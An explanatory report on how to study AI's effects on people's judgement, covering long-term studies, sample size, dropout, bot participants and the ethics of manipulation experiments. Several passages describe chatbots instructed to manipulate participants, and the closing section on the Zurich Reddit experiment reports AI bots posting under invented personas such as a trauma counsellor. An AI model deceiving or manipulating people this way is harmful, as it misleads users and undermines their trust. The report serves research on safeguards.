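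The researchers also couldn't see who used AI. The practice records and test results come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether students who rushed through practice did poorly later. The comparison will become less useful as chatbots get better at reading graphs and operating a browser, because students will be able to give them graph problems too.

### Reading the logs

Conversation logs show more directly how people check AI answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used 98,007 conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to give to researchers. A language model labelled whether the user's reply to each answer accepted it and moved on, checked it ("What is your source?") or challenged it with a correction. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 replies that followed a checkable answer.

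Biswas and Lin then examined whether questioning one answer makes people more likely to question the next. Users questioned an answer 25.5 percentage points more often if they had questioned the previous one. Much of this difference could arise because some users question more answers throughout a conversation, or because some topics prompt more questions. When Biswas and Lin compared each conversation with its own average to remove these stable differences, the difference became −2.9 points.

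The negative figure is probably an artefact of short conversations. If a user questions one answer out of three, the two replies that accept an answer fall below the conversation's average of one in three. Questioning an answer therefore seems to make people less likely to question the next, even if it has no effect. In conversations with at least ten usable replies, the figure was +3.9 points. A statistical correction gave +7.6 points in conversations with at least five usable replies, though Biswas and Lin treat this as only a rough check. Most of the original 25.5 points therefore reflects differences between conversations.

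This method follows turns within a conversation, but researchers could apply it to a longer study by recording each month how often each person checks answers, then comparing each monthly figure with that person's own average. They would need many months of data for each person to avoid the same bias.

They would also have to account for gaps in the logs. Someone who checks an answer in a search engine and returns satisfied is counted as having accepted it. People who share conversations may not be typical, and those who left after an answer are missing. One person reviewed a sample of the model's labels and agreed with about 90% of those that marked a reply as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

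Even a perfect record of how often people check AI answers would be hard to interpret. If people check less in 2028 than in 2026, they may have become careless, or the answers may have become more reliable. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong and whether people still checked those. They would also need to record whether each answer gave people anything to check, such as a source. In these logs, 31.9% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address.

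### A year without a comparison group

Some studies observe people who use AI over time. The Russian news site Afisha Daily describes one, published in SAGE Open, that followed 90 master's students in education for two semesters. They worked in 18 teams and could use ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other tools. Over the year, students copied finished answers less often and used AI for more complex tasks. But among low achievers, the share of interactions in which they checked and reworked the AI's answers fell from 33.2% to 8.9%.

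The fall is large, and a one-session experiment could not have found it. But the study had no control group, so harder assignments, end-of-year tiredness or teams leaving the work to their strongest members may have caused it. If the achievement groups were based on the same coursework, students may have been classed as low achievers partly because they had stopped checking. Teammates also influence one another, so 90 students in 18 teams provide less evidence than 90 students working separately would. The researchers say that the study doesn't prove that AI use damages students' abilities. It is most useful for suggesting whom a randomised trial should include, since an average over all 90 students would have hidden the decline.

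### The disappearing control group

Fewer and fewer people are willing to go without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem when measuring how AI affects experienced programmers' speed. In its first experiment, in early 2025, programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly selected which ones they could use AI for.

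METR's second experiment suggested that AI now saved programmers time, but METR considers the estimates unreliable because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made these problems worse.

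A long study of reasoning would also lose people who are unwilling to give up AI, and they may be the ones whose habits have changed most. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give it up for $40 a week. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks that participants can't choose, and assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. It expects the last option to put off even more people. Short experiments and fixed tasks also reveal little about habits, because habits take time to form and concern what people choose to do.

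Secret use of AI is already a problem in short online experiments and is even harder to prevent in long ones. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a laboratory experiment at Middlebury College, two supervisors per room used seating charts to record students who broke the rules, and the students later answered a survey about their AI use. Nobody can supervise people like this for a year. If 40% of a no-AI group secretly uses AI and 20% of the AI group stops using it, the two groups differ in AI use by only 40 percentage points, and a true effect of 10 points would appear as 4.

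Dropout distorts comparisons more when it is uneven between groups. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 26% of the one-day group left before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because people in the two-week group stood to earn $80 for complying and the others less than $6. If the least lonely people in the one-day group left, giving up AI would seem to reduce loneliness more than it did. The researchers got similar results after reweighting the data, but reweighting can only correct for measured characteristics. Kirk and colleagues paid an hourly wage plus bonuses for completed weeks. They kept 91% of the people who started, and dropout did not differ between groups.

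The assistant may also change during the study. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running their own copy of Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download, but it was much smaller than the leading commercial models. An update to a commercial chatbot would normally reach every arm at once, so the arms would still be comparable, but the result would be an average over several versions.

The AI product tested in a long study may no longer exist by the time the study ends. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Results probably stay useful for longer if a study varies something basic, such as whether people see the AI's answer before or after trying the problem themselves.

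### No long comparison of safeguards

None of these long studies compares safeguards for people's judgement. The closest is by Kirk and colleagues, who gave half their participants an assistant with no memory of earlier conversations, partly because limiting what an assistant knows about its user might limit attachment. People whose assistant had a memory saw it as slightly more like a friend (by 3 points out of 100), but most other outcomes did not differ detectably. The comparison tested attachment, not whether people could still recognise bad advice.

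Comparing safeguards should be easier than measuring the effect of AI itself, because nobody has to give it up. Programmers who refused to work without AI could still take part. Researchers could recruit people who use a chatbot every day and randomly assign them to alerts, to a rule that they answer before consulting it, or to no change. A browser extension like the one Zhao and colleagues used could deliver the safeguards and record what people do. The trial would show which safeguard leaves people with better habits, but not how those habits compare with those of people who never use AI.

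After several months, researchers could switch off the safeguards without warning for a few weeks and continue recording. People who had learned to check would still open sources and try problems themselves before asking the AI. If participants stopped doing this as soon as the prompts stopped, their checking had depended on the safeguard.

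## How large must a study be, and what can make its result misleading?

A study can miss a useful safeguard because too few people took part. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. The Wharton business school's guidelines on sample size (2021) give 80% power as a common benchmark, along with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. A study that meets this benchmark still has a one in five chance of missing a real effect.

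The required sample depends mainly on the size of the effect. Let *d* be the difference between the averages of two arms, in standard deviations, and *n* the number of people in each arm. The estimate of *d* has a standard error (its typical chance error) of √(2/*n*). For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. An estimate needs 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and another 0.84 to clear that bar 80% of the time. Solving for *n* gives:

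*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

An effect of 0.5 therefore needs about 63 people per arm, and an effect of 0.2 needs about 392. These figures use 15.7 rather than the rounded 16. With 30 people per arm, as in the AI Watchdog study, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about 0.72 or more. If about half of people choose "yes" in a yes-or-no decision, 0.2 standard deviations is roughly 10 percentage points.

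Many studies are too small to reliably detect effects of that size. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners of human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes what people can do. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A study of 110 people split evenly between two arms has 80% power only for effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or larger.

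Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 30 people per arm, a difference has to exceed about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, the study will detect it about a third of the time. When it does, it will overstate the effect by roughly 70% on average. Another team that plans its trial around the published figure will recruit too few people.

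*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better estimate. It also sets a threshold of *p* < .005 for new causal claims, which raises the 16 in the formula to about 27. In one of its examples, a study with 30 people per arm has less than 20% power to detect an effect of 0.4. That is correct at the .005 threshold, where power is about 10%, but not at the usual .05 threshold, where it is about 33%.

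In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) are more worried about missing a real effect. They study whether AI helps people cause harm, and they recommend 95% power at the 5% significance level, which takes about 26 / *d*² people per arm. Either recommendation increases the sample by about two-thirds. Missing a real benefit is probably the worse mistake for a cheap, unobtrusive safeguard, but a compulsory pause that would annoy millions of users needs stronger evidence that it works.

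### Several decisions from each person

Asking each participant for more decisions is cheaper than recruiting more participants. But ten decisions from one person provide less information than one decision from each of ten people, because someone who trusts the assistant once will probably trust it again. If each person makes *m* decisions, and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person, the study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many decisions as a study that takes one decision from each person.

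For an effect of 0.2, an arm needs 392 people who make one decision each. If they make ten decisions each and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the arm needs about 1,450 decisions from 145 people. Each further decision per person reduces the number of people needed by less, and even with unlimited decisions the arm would need about 118 people (392 × 0.3).

Researchers who analysed those 1,450 decisions as if they came from 1,450 people would get confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. The same formula applies when researchers assign whole classes or teams to a safeguard, where *m* is the group size.

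### Why comparing safeguards costs more than testing one

Suppose an alert reduces compliance by 0.5 standard deviations and a required pause reduces it by 0.4. About 100 people per arm are enough to show that each works better than no safeguard. Detecting the difference of 0.1 between them takes about 1,570 per arm. Orchinik and Rand had 1,216 people in three arms and found no significant difference between their general and specific warnings (*p* = .86).

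A trial with five arms has ten pairs to compare (5 × 4 / 2). If no safeguard had any effect, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive nearly 30% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here gives 0.5%. At that level, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 2,660 people per arm, or 13,300 in total. That is more than 100 times the 126 people needed to show that the alert works.

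Researchers can reduce the correction needed for multiple comparisons by choosing a few comparisons in advance, such as each safeguard against no safeguard. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected *p*-values, because a strict correction can make a study miss a real risk.

A safeguard isn't necessarily better than another because it differed significantly from the control group and the other did not. The AI Watchdog alerts are an example, as explained earlier. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives this mistake as one reason why so many small studies seem to show that an effect depends on circumstances.

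To test whether a safeguard improves discernment, researchers must compare how much it reduces acceptance of bad advice with how much it reduces acceptance of good advice. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects an interaction. Estimating it requires four group averages instead of two, which doubles the standard error for the same total sample.

In Gelman's main example, the interaction is half the size of the average effect. For instance, a safeguard might reduce acceptance of bad advice by 25 points and of good advice by 15. The average effect is then 20 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two reductions, is 10. Because the interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, a study needs 16 times (4²) as many people to detect it as to detect the average effect with the same power. A study with 80% power for the average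 effect has only 10% power for this interaction, and the interactions it does find significant are estimated, on average, at more than three times their true size.

The multiple of 16 depends on the size of the interaction. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times the sample, the figure in the 2026 guidelines. The table applies the same arithmetic to a safeguard that reduces acceptance of bad advice by 0.5 standard deviations. Each trial in the table has four arms, covering good and bad advice with and without the safeguard. A trial with only bad advice would need 126 people.

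| Reduction in acceptance of good advice | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|
| None | About 500 |
| 0.15 standard deviations | About 1,020 |
| 0.30 standard deviations | About 3,140 |

A study therefore needs fairly few participants to identify a safeguard that doesn't affect how people use good advice, but many to identify one that is only slightly selective. Giving each participant both good and bad advice would reduce the number needed, but it would also change what participants expect.

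### When a study finds no difference

A non-significant result does not show that a safeguard has no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. Showing that two safeguards differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,700 people per arm, even if the safeguards are equally good.

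Orchinik and Rand's null result on trust in generative AI is useful because it makes a large loss of trust unlikely. The 95% interval for the warnings' effect runs from a fall of 2.35 points out of 100 to a rise of 0.69. By contrast, the interval in the trial of ChatGPT's standard disclaimer was too wide to show that the notice had no effect.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the pursuit of statistical power altogether. After trying out a protocol with volunteers, its research team concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. This is good advice for developing a safeguard, since a team that watches 20 people close an alert unread doesn't need a large trial to confirm the problem. But a company choosing between an alert and a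 pause needs to test more than 20 people to find out which works better.

### Guessing the purpose, and knowing the arm

A large study can still give a misleading result if its arms differ in more than the safeguard. Participants who are warned about manipulation, for example, also learn what the experiment is about. Some may then resist the assistant because they think the researchers want them to, or because they don't want to look gullible.

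Researchers can show the control group an equally long message on another subject, or collect the outcome days later in a seemingly unrelated survey. They can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing. But participants who guessed its purpose may not admit it, and excluding those who do would remove more people from the warned group than from the control group.

In a drug trial, a dummy pill stops patients from knowing which arm they are in. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that hiding the arm from participants is often impossible in AI studies, because participants can see what they are using. Researchers can still hide the arm from the people who score and analyse the results. This prevents the researchers' hopes from affecting the scores, but it doesn't change what participants expect.

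The closest thing to a placebo alert is one shown as often as the real alerts but at random moments. If random alerts protected people as well as real ones, the benefit would come from the interruption and not from detecting manipulation. They are an imperfect placebo, though, because some would appear beside good advice and discourage people from following it.

Whether participants' expectations are a problem depends on the research question. If people are more careful because they believe an alert protects them, the company that installs it still benefits, though the benefit may disappear once users see the alert fail.

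### People who leave

Uneven dropout can make the groups differ even after random assignment. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of the control group and 11.6% of the group given the specific warning left after assignment. If easily annoyed people leave when they see a warning, those who stay may be more cooperative than the control group.

An invented example shows how much dropout can matter. In the control arm, 10% of people drop out and 60% of the rest follow bad advice. In the warning arm, 20% drop out and 50% of the rest follow it. The warning seems to reduce compliance by 10 points. But any number of the people who dropped out, from none to all, might have followed the advice, so compliance among everyone assigned could be anywhere from 54% to 64% in the control arm and from 40% to 60% in the warning arm. The true effect could therefore be anything from a 24-point reduction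 to a 6-point increase.

These are extreme assumptions, but calculating the range shows readers how much the result depends on the missing people. It is better to prevent dropout by paying people to finish and assigning them to arms as late as possible. Orchinik and Rand asked their initial questions before assignment, so people who quit during them could not make the arms unequal. But late assignment can't prevent dropout caused by the safeguard itself.

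Time limits can have a similar effect. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, timed people as they tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, with or without an AI agent. One in five sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit before the work was finished, while every session with it ended within the limit. The agent roughly halved the recorded time, but its true benefit was probably larger, because the unfinished sessions would have taken more than three hours to complete.

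### Participants who use AI, or are AI

People who are paid to answer questions online can get a chatbot to answer for them, and some participants may be bots. If such participants make up 20% of a sample and ignore the safeguard, the measured effect shrinks by 20%, and the study needs about 56% more people to detect it. Chatbot answers can also make the effect look too large, because a language model may respond to every word of a warning that people would skim.

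Orchinik and Rand removed 312 of 2,361 recruits from their first experiment and 144 of 1,555 from their second for failing attention or bot checks. These figures don't show how many were bots. The 2026 guidelines recommend looking for very fast completion, identical answers and duplicate IP addresses. But a capable model can probably pass a written attention check, and its operator can slow it down to avoid finishing suspiciously fast. Supervising participants in person is more reliable but too expensive for most large samples.

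Participants in a no-AI control group sometimes use AI secretly, as in Shen and Tamkin's pilots, but they may also use it unintentionally. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety evaluations, notes that search engines increasingly include AI, so a control group with ordinary web access may get some AI help.

The practitioners suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites and offering an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. An amnesty depends on participants being honest. Researchers should still include those who confess in the main analysis, and use their answers to estimate how much AI the control group used. Rewarding good performance makes a task more realistic, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

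### Few topics, and a changing model

A study with thousands of participants may still use only two topics and one prompt. Suppose the standard deviation of a warning's effect across topics is 5 points. The average effect over two topics would typically differ from the average over all topics by about 3.5 points, and recruiting more participants would not reduce this error. With 15 topics, the error would fall to about 1.3 points.

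Orchinik and Rand used 15 political questions in their second experiment. Across both experiments, they found no significant variation by topic in the warnings' effects. This is only mildly reassuring, because each combination of topic and arm in the second experiment had only about 27 people. Researchers can pick topics and prompts at random from a long list, but they still have to decide what goes on the list.

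The assistant may also change during the study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a public model began refusing more requests while the team was preparing a cybersecurity experiment. If researchers run the control arm in March and the alert arm in April, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of the alert.

Assigning people to all arms throughout the study prevents that mistake. Researchers can also record the exact model version and ask the provider to keep it fixed. But the provider may not agree, and changes to its safety filters or hidden instructions can alter the model's behaviour even when the model itself stays the same.

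### How far do results travel?

Most of the experiments described so far used paid volunteers, many recruited through online platforms. According to the 2026 guidelines, such volunteers tend to be more comfortable with technology and more used to experiments than the people a study is meant to represent. Experienced participants may suspect a trick sooner than ordinary users, but they may also read less carefully because little depends on their answers. Researchers can't tell which tendency is stronger without testing other groups.

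Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. People investing their own savings might check advice without prompting, which would reduce a safeguard's effect, but they might also be anxious and easier to pressure. Short tasks probably make warnings look more effective than they would be over longer use, since participants have no time to get used to them, but they also give a manipulative assistant little time to gain someone's trust. Results from one country may not apply in another, given the differences Google DeepMind found between the UK, the US and India.

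Users also change as they gain experience with AI. One practitioner expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first but perhaps to succeed with it after six months of learning. Experience might also help people notice an assistant's mistakes, or it might make them complacent. Researchers can measure experience beforehand and balance it across arms, but they can't recruit people who already have the habits of future users.

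### Which findings should survive a stronger model?

New models appear faster than researchers can repeat large trials. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier experiments to work out how benchmark scores relate to a model's effect on people, then predicting a new model's effect from its scores. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks or when a prediction looked worrying. This would save time, but it requires many comparable experiments. Benchmark scores also often rise together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter for the effect on people. Predicting the effects of safeguards would be harder still, because counts of manipulative cues have been poor predictors of how far people's beliefs move.

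Until such predictions are possible, readers can ask whether a finding depends on a weakness of the model tested. For example, some people caught GPT-3.5's mistakes because it contradicted itself, which a stronger model may do less often. The accuracy of an automatic monitor is also likely to change, since the monitor and the manipulation it has to detect may both improve. The size of any persuasion effect is likewise specific to the model tested.

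Findings about human attention and motivation should last longer. People will probably still prefer flattering answers, stop reading warnings they see every day and learn nothing from labels that repeat what they already know. They will still face a trade-off between rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, and general distrust will do more harm as assistants improve.

Orchinik and Rand provide a little evidence that warnings can work with more than one model. Their general warning reduced attitude change by 1.81 points with GPT-4.1 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.89) and by 3.23 points with Grok 4.5, though the Grok interval just included zero. The two experiments covered different topics, so they don't show how the choice of model affected the result.

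The ranking of safeguards is harder to predict. A more capable assistant might praise a warned user's caution and then offer selective evidence. This would probably weaken a general warning more than it would weaken a notice that reveals the assistant's actual instructions, but this is speculation.

### What should researchers report?

Readers can judge these limits only if researchers describe what they did. One practitioner complained that reports on new AI models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something complex. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

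Paskov and colleagues recommend stating exactly what the control group could use, which model version participants had and how experienced participants were with AI. If some details are sensitive, researchers can share them with a restricted group and publish a less detailed account. One practitioner suggested asking decision-makers before a study what its possible results would mean in practice, which makes it harder to reinterpret an inconvenient result later. Paskov and colleagues want policy to draw on several studies with different designs. Their evidence comes mainly from American researchers, many of whom studied biological risks, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

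The 2026 guidelines contain 33 recommendations. Researchers should preregister one main outcome, report exclusions and dropout, and give each effect in its original units with a confidence interval. They should also check every arm for harms such as lost skills, and disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that a report on a small study should state which effects it had enough power to detect. The 2026 guidelines are a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

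They also include a template for stating a result. Applied to Orchinik and Rand's experiments, it gives roughly this: among Americans recruited online who discussed politics with a model instructed to change their views, a short warning reduced the change within one session by about 2 points out of 100 (0.7 to 3.4), compared with no warning. Claims about honest assistants, other subjects or later conversations need more evidence. This wording is much harder to misunderstand than "warnings halve AI persuasion".

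### A checklist for readers

1. How many people did each arm have? Dividing 4 by the square root of that number gives the smallest effect, in standard deviations, that the study could reliably detect.
2. Did the researchers choose the main outcome before collecting data, and does the headline result use it?
3. If they call one safeguard better than another, did they compare the two directly?
4. Did they test whether people still accepted good advice?
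5. How many people left each arm, and could those people have changed the result?
6. Could participants have used AI secretly, or could some have been bots?
7. How many topics, prompts and models does the conclusion rest on?
8. If the researchers report no effect, does the confidence interval exclude effects large enough to matter?
9. Did they measure the outcome minutes later or weeks later?
10. Would the result still make sense if the assistant argued better and made fewer mistakes?

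## What may researchers do to participants?

Researchers can test a safeguard only if participants face something it could protect them from. But telling participants exactly what they will face also protects them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its influence on them. A consent form that disclosed the instructions would protect participants in every arm of a trial, including the control arm, and leave little influence for the tested safeguard to reduce. Researchers who study manipulation therefore usually hide something from participants, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

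### Who decides, and by what rules?

In the US, what researchers may do to participants depends on three principles from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, and protecting those who can't decide for themselves. Beneficence means avoiding harm and making sure any risk is worth taking. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Even harmless deception conflicts with respect for persons, because participants agree to something other than what happens to them.

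Institutional review boards apply these principles to individual studies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the main American rules, known as the Common Rule or 45 CFR 46. Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board has at least five members, including one whose main interests are not scientific and one with no ties to the institution. To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce.

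Some studies can skip full review because they involve only a "benign behavioral intervention". The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect, and researchers must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Participants must be adults who have agreed to take part. If researchers deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose, the participants must have agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled.

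In recommendations published by HHS (2017), an advisory committee interprets "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. Playing music in nursing-home patients' rooms every night for two weeks would be harmless but would last too long. A simulated dating app that ends in rejection for every student would not qualify either, even if the students know that the researchers are withholding something, because many would feel humiliated. By these standards, a ten-minute chat with a biased shopping assistant could probably qualify, but a four-week trial could not, and a chatbot that exploits someone's guilt about a friend probably could not either.

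For other studies, a board can alter or waive the usual consent requirements, but only if:

1. the study involves no more than minimal risk;
2. researchers could not practicably do it without the change;
3. researchers who use identifiable information could not practicably do without it;
4. the change will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
5. participants receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

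A board may still approve a riskier study, but it can't use this provision to let researchers hide the risk. A riskier manipulation experiment would therefore need fuller disclosure, which might defeat the experiment's purpose.

Minimal risk means harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. People encounter pushy adverts and flattering chatbots every day, so many single-session experiments probably meet this standard. If manipulative assistants became common, however, the same wording could permit harsher experiments, because daily life would be riskier. A review board can avoid this by comparing the study with the daily life of someone who is reasonably well protected.

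The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A chatbot experiment that a company funds itself generally falls outside the rule, although state or foreign law may apply. Akbulut and colleagues submitted their studies to an internal Google DeepMind board chaired by independent academics. Independent chairs make it harder for a company to approve whatever suits it, but the company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants.

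### What should people know beforehand?

The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) advises researchers not to deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Taken literally, this would rule out many manipulation experiments, since some people would refuse if they knew a chatbot was going to manipulate them.

Researchers can disclose the risk without giving the details. Brown University recommends telling people that researchers won't explain some parts of the study until it ends. A more informative consent form might say that the assistant may give sound advice or try to influence participants against their interests, and that they will learn which at the end, so anyone who dislikes the idea can decline.

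This wording is close to the general warning that Orchinik and Rand found to reduce persuasion. If every arm received it, the comparison between arms would still be fair, but the control group would already be wary, so the safeguard might seem less useful than it would be to ordinary users. Researchers could ask for consent a few weeks earlier, when people join a pool of volunteers, so that the effect of the wording has time to fade. They could also randomly assign two acceptable consent forms, one more explicit than the other, and measure how much the wording matters.

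### Whom should researchers exclude?

The Common Rule requires fair selection of participants and extra protection for people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making, and people with little money or education. For a manipulation study, a board should probably also exclude people in a mental health crisis and those prone to delusions. Screening questions will miss some of them, because someone who needs the fee may conceal a diagnosis and someone who is becoming delusional may not realise it. So researchers also need to choose topics that are unlikely to hurt anyone the screening misses.

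When studies exclude the people whom manipulation could hurt most, researchers learn less about them than about other people. A warning that makes most adults more careful might frighten someone who believes that machines are plotting against them. Researchers can study these people without exposing them to a new threat, for example by asking patients and clinicians to review a warning, or by offering a safeguard for an assistant that patients already use.

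### When should a session stop?

Participants may leave at any time without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to. That right is hard to reconcile with requiring a minimum number of messages. Smith and colleagues required at least seven in the DISARM trial and acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure whether, when and why people would leave. Leaving is often the best response to a manipulative assistant, so a trial could give full payment to people who quit and count quitting as an outcome.

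Researchers should also decide in advance which signs will make them end a session. These might include talk of self-harm, a belief that the chatbot is sending secret messages, or a plan to act on its advice with real money. Software can check for these signs, but a person must be available to help. BYU's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* makes the lead researcher responsible for monitoring participants in distress and responding appropriately. Researchers should keep stopped sessions in the analysis, since the manipulative arm will probably have more of them.

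### Does debriefing remove the false belief?

According to Radford University's *Deception in Research* (2024), researchers should explain a deception as early as feasible, preferably when participation ends, and let participants withdraw their data. Colorado College's *IRB Concerns* lets researchers ask to skip debriefing if it would cause harm without significant benefit. That exception should be rare in manipulation studies, because participants would leave the study still believing what the chatbot told them.

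Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz. A quiz can test whether people understood what the researchers did, but not whether their beliefs returned to what they were before the study.

People can understand a correction and still hold the belief it corrected. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them made-up scores. Even after learning that the scores were made up, people given high scores rated their ability higher than people given low scores did. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also explained how first impressions can persist after the evidence for them is discredited. Later research on misinformation found a similar pattern, called the continued influence effect, in which people remember a correction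 but still reason from the false information.

The DISARM trial is a partial test with a chatbot. Smith and colleagues revealed the hidden objective to everyone and asked them to rate the advice again. Participants who had used DISARM still rated it less favourably than the control group, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. A single explanation at the end therefore had less effect than explanations during the conversation plus the same reveal. But the researchers didn't ask people to rate the original belief again, so nobody knows how much of the control group's 15-point shift remained. Adding that question would take almost no effort, and researchers could then offer more help to anyone whose belief had not moved back.

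Debriefing can also leave people warier of AI assistants. Between the start of the DISARM trial and the end of the debriefing, general trust in them fell in both arms. The drop may reflect healthy caution, or it may discourage people from using good advice. Researchers should at least make clear in the debriefing that they had instructed this particular chatbot to manipulate.

### What harmless stand-ins can't measure

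Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers can't defend causing real harm in an experiment, and the charities, funds and supplements in their study were fictitious. In the policy task, they also barred participants from leaving the browser window, so that nobody could look up the charities and discover the deception. This kept the story believable but removed a protection people normally have, which is being able to check what they are told.

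Smith and colleagues studied manipulation through short-term belief shifts because they wanted to avoid causing lasting harm. That seems reasonable, but they measured beliefs only within one session, so they can't rule out that the shifts lasted for weeks, as shifts did in some other chatbot experiments.

Neither stand-in shows whether someone would lose their savings, abandon a treatment or cut off a friend. Akbulut and colleagues say the areas that still need study include mental health, companionship and romance, as well as highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people. Experiments in these areas would also be the hardest to justify.

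Researchers who want to measure how long the effects of manipulation last have to delay the debriefing, which leaves false beliefs uncorrected. A month's delay does little damage if the belief is about an invented fund, but could lose participants money if it is about how to manage their finances. Researchers could instead debrief participants immediately and invite them back a month later to face a different manipulative assistant. This would test whether a safeguard's protection lasts, although the debriefing would also have taught participants something.

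### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

In April 2025, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, told members that they had been subjects in an experiment. Over four months, University of Zurich researchers had used AI bots to post 1,783 comments there without telling anyone, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

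The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. One saw only the post. Another also received the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from their earlier posts. For the third, the researchers trained a model on comments that had already changed minds on the forum. They said a team member reviewed every comment. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots still posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers falsely told the model in its instructions that users had given informed consent.

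The researchers said the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university said the committee had warned them that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers did not follow the recommendations, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). A US review board under the Common Rule can require changes or reject a study, so approval in Zurich meant less than an American reader might assume.

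The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules", according to a statement quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The university formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal. The researchers agreed not to publish. The ethics committee promised to review studies more strictly and, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, to coordinate with online communities.

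News coverage focused on a draft finding that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. PC Gamer put the finding in the headline of *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The evidence for it is weak because the researchers randomised posts between versions of the AI, not between AI and human commenters, so the human comments may have differed in timing or in the posts they answered.

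The researchers' defence has some merit. Members of this forum ask others to change their minds, and announcing the study would have made them look for bots and spoiled any test of whether they notice bots unprompted. But other teams have measured AI persuasion with volunteers, so most of the research question could have been studied without secrecy. Nobody on the forum could decline to take part, and the researchers couldn't reliably screen out children or people in distress. Someone with a history of abuse might have confided in the invented survivor, and reviewing the comments beforehand could not have prevented that.

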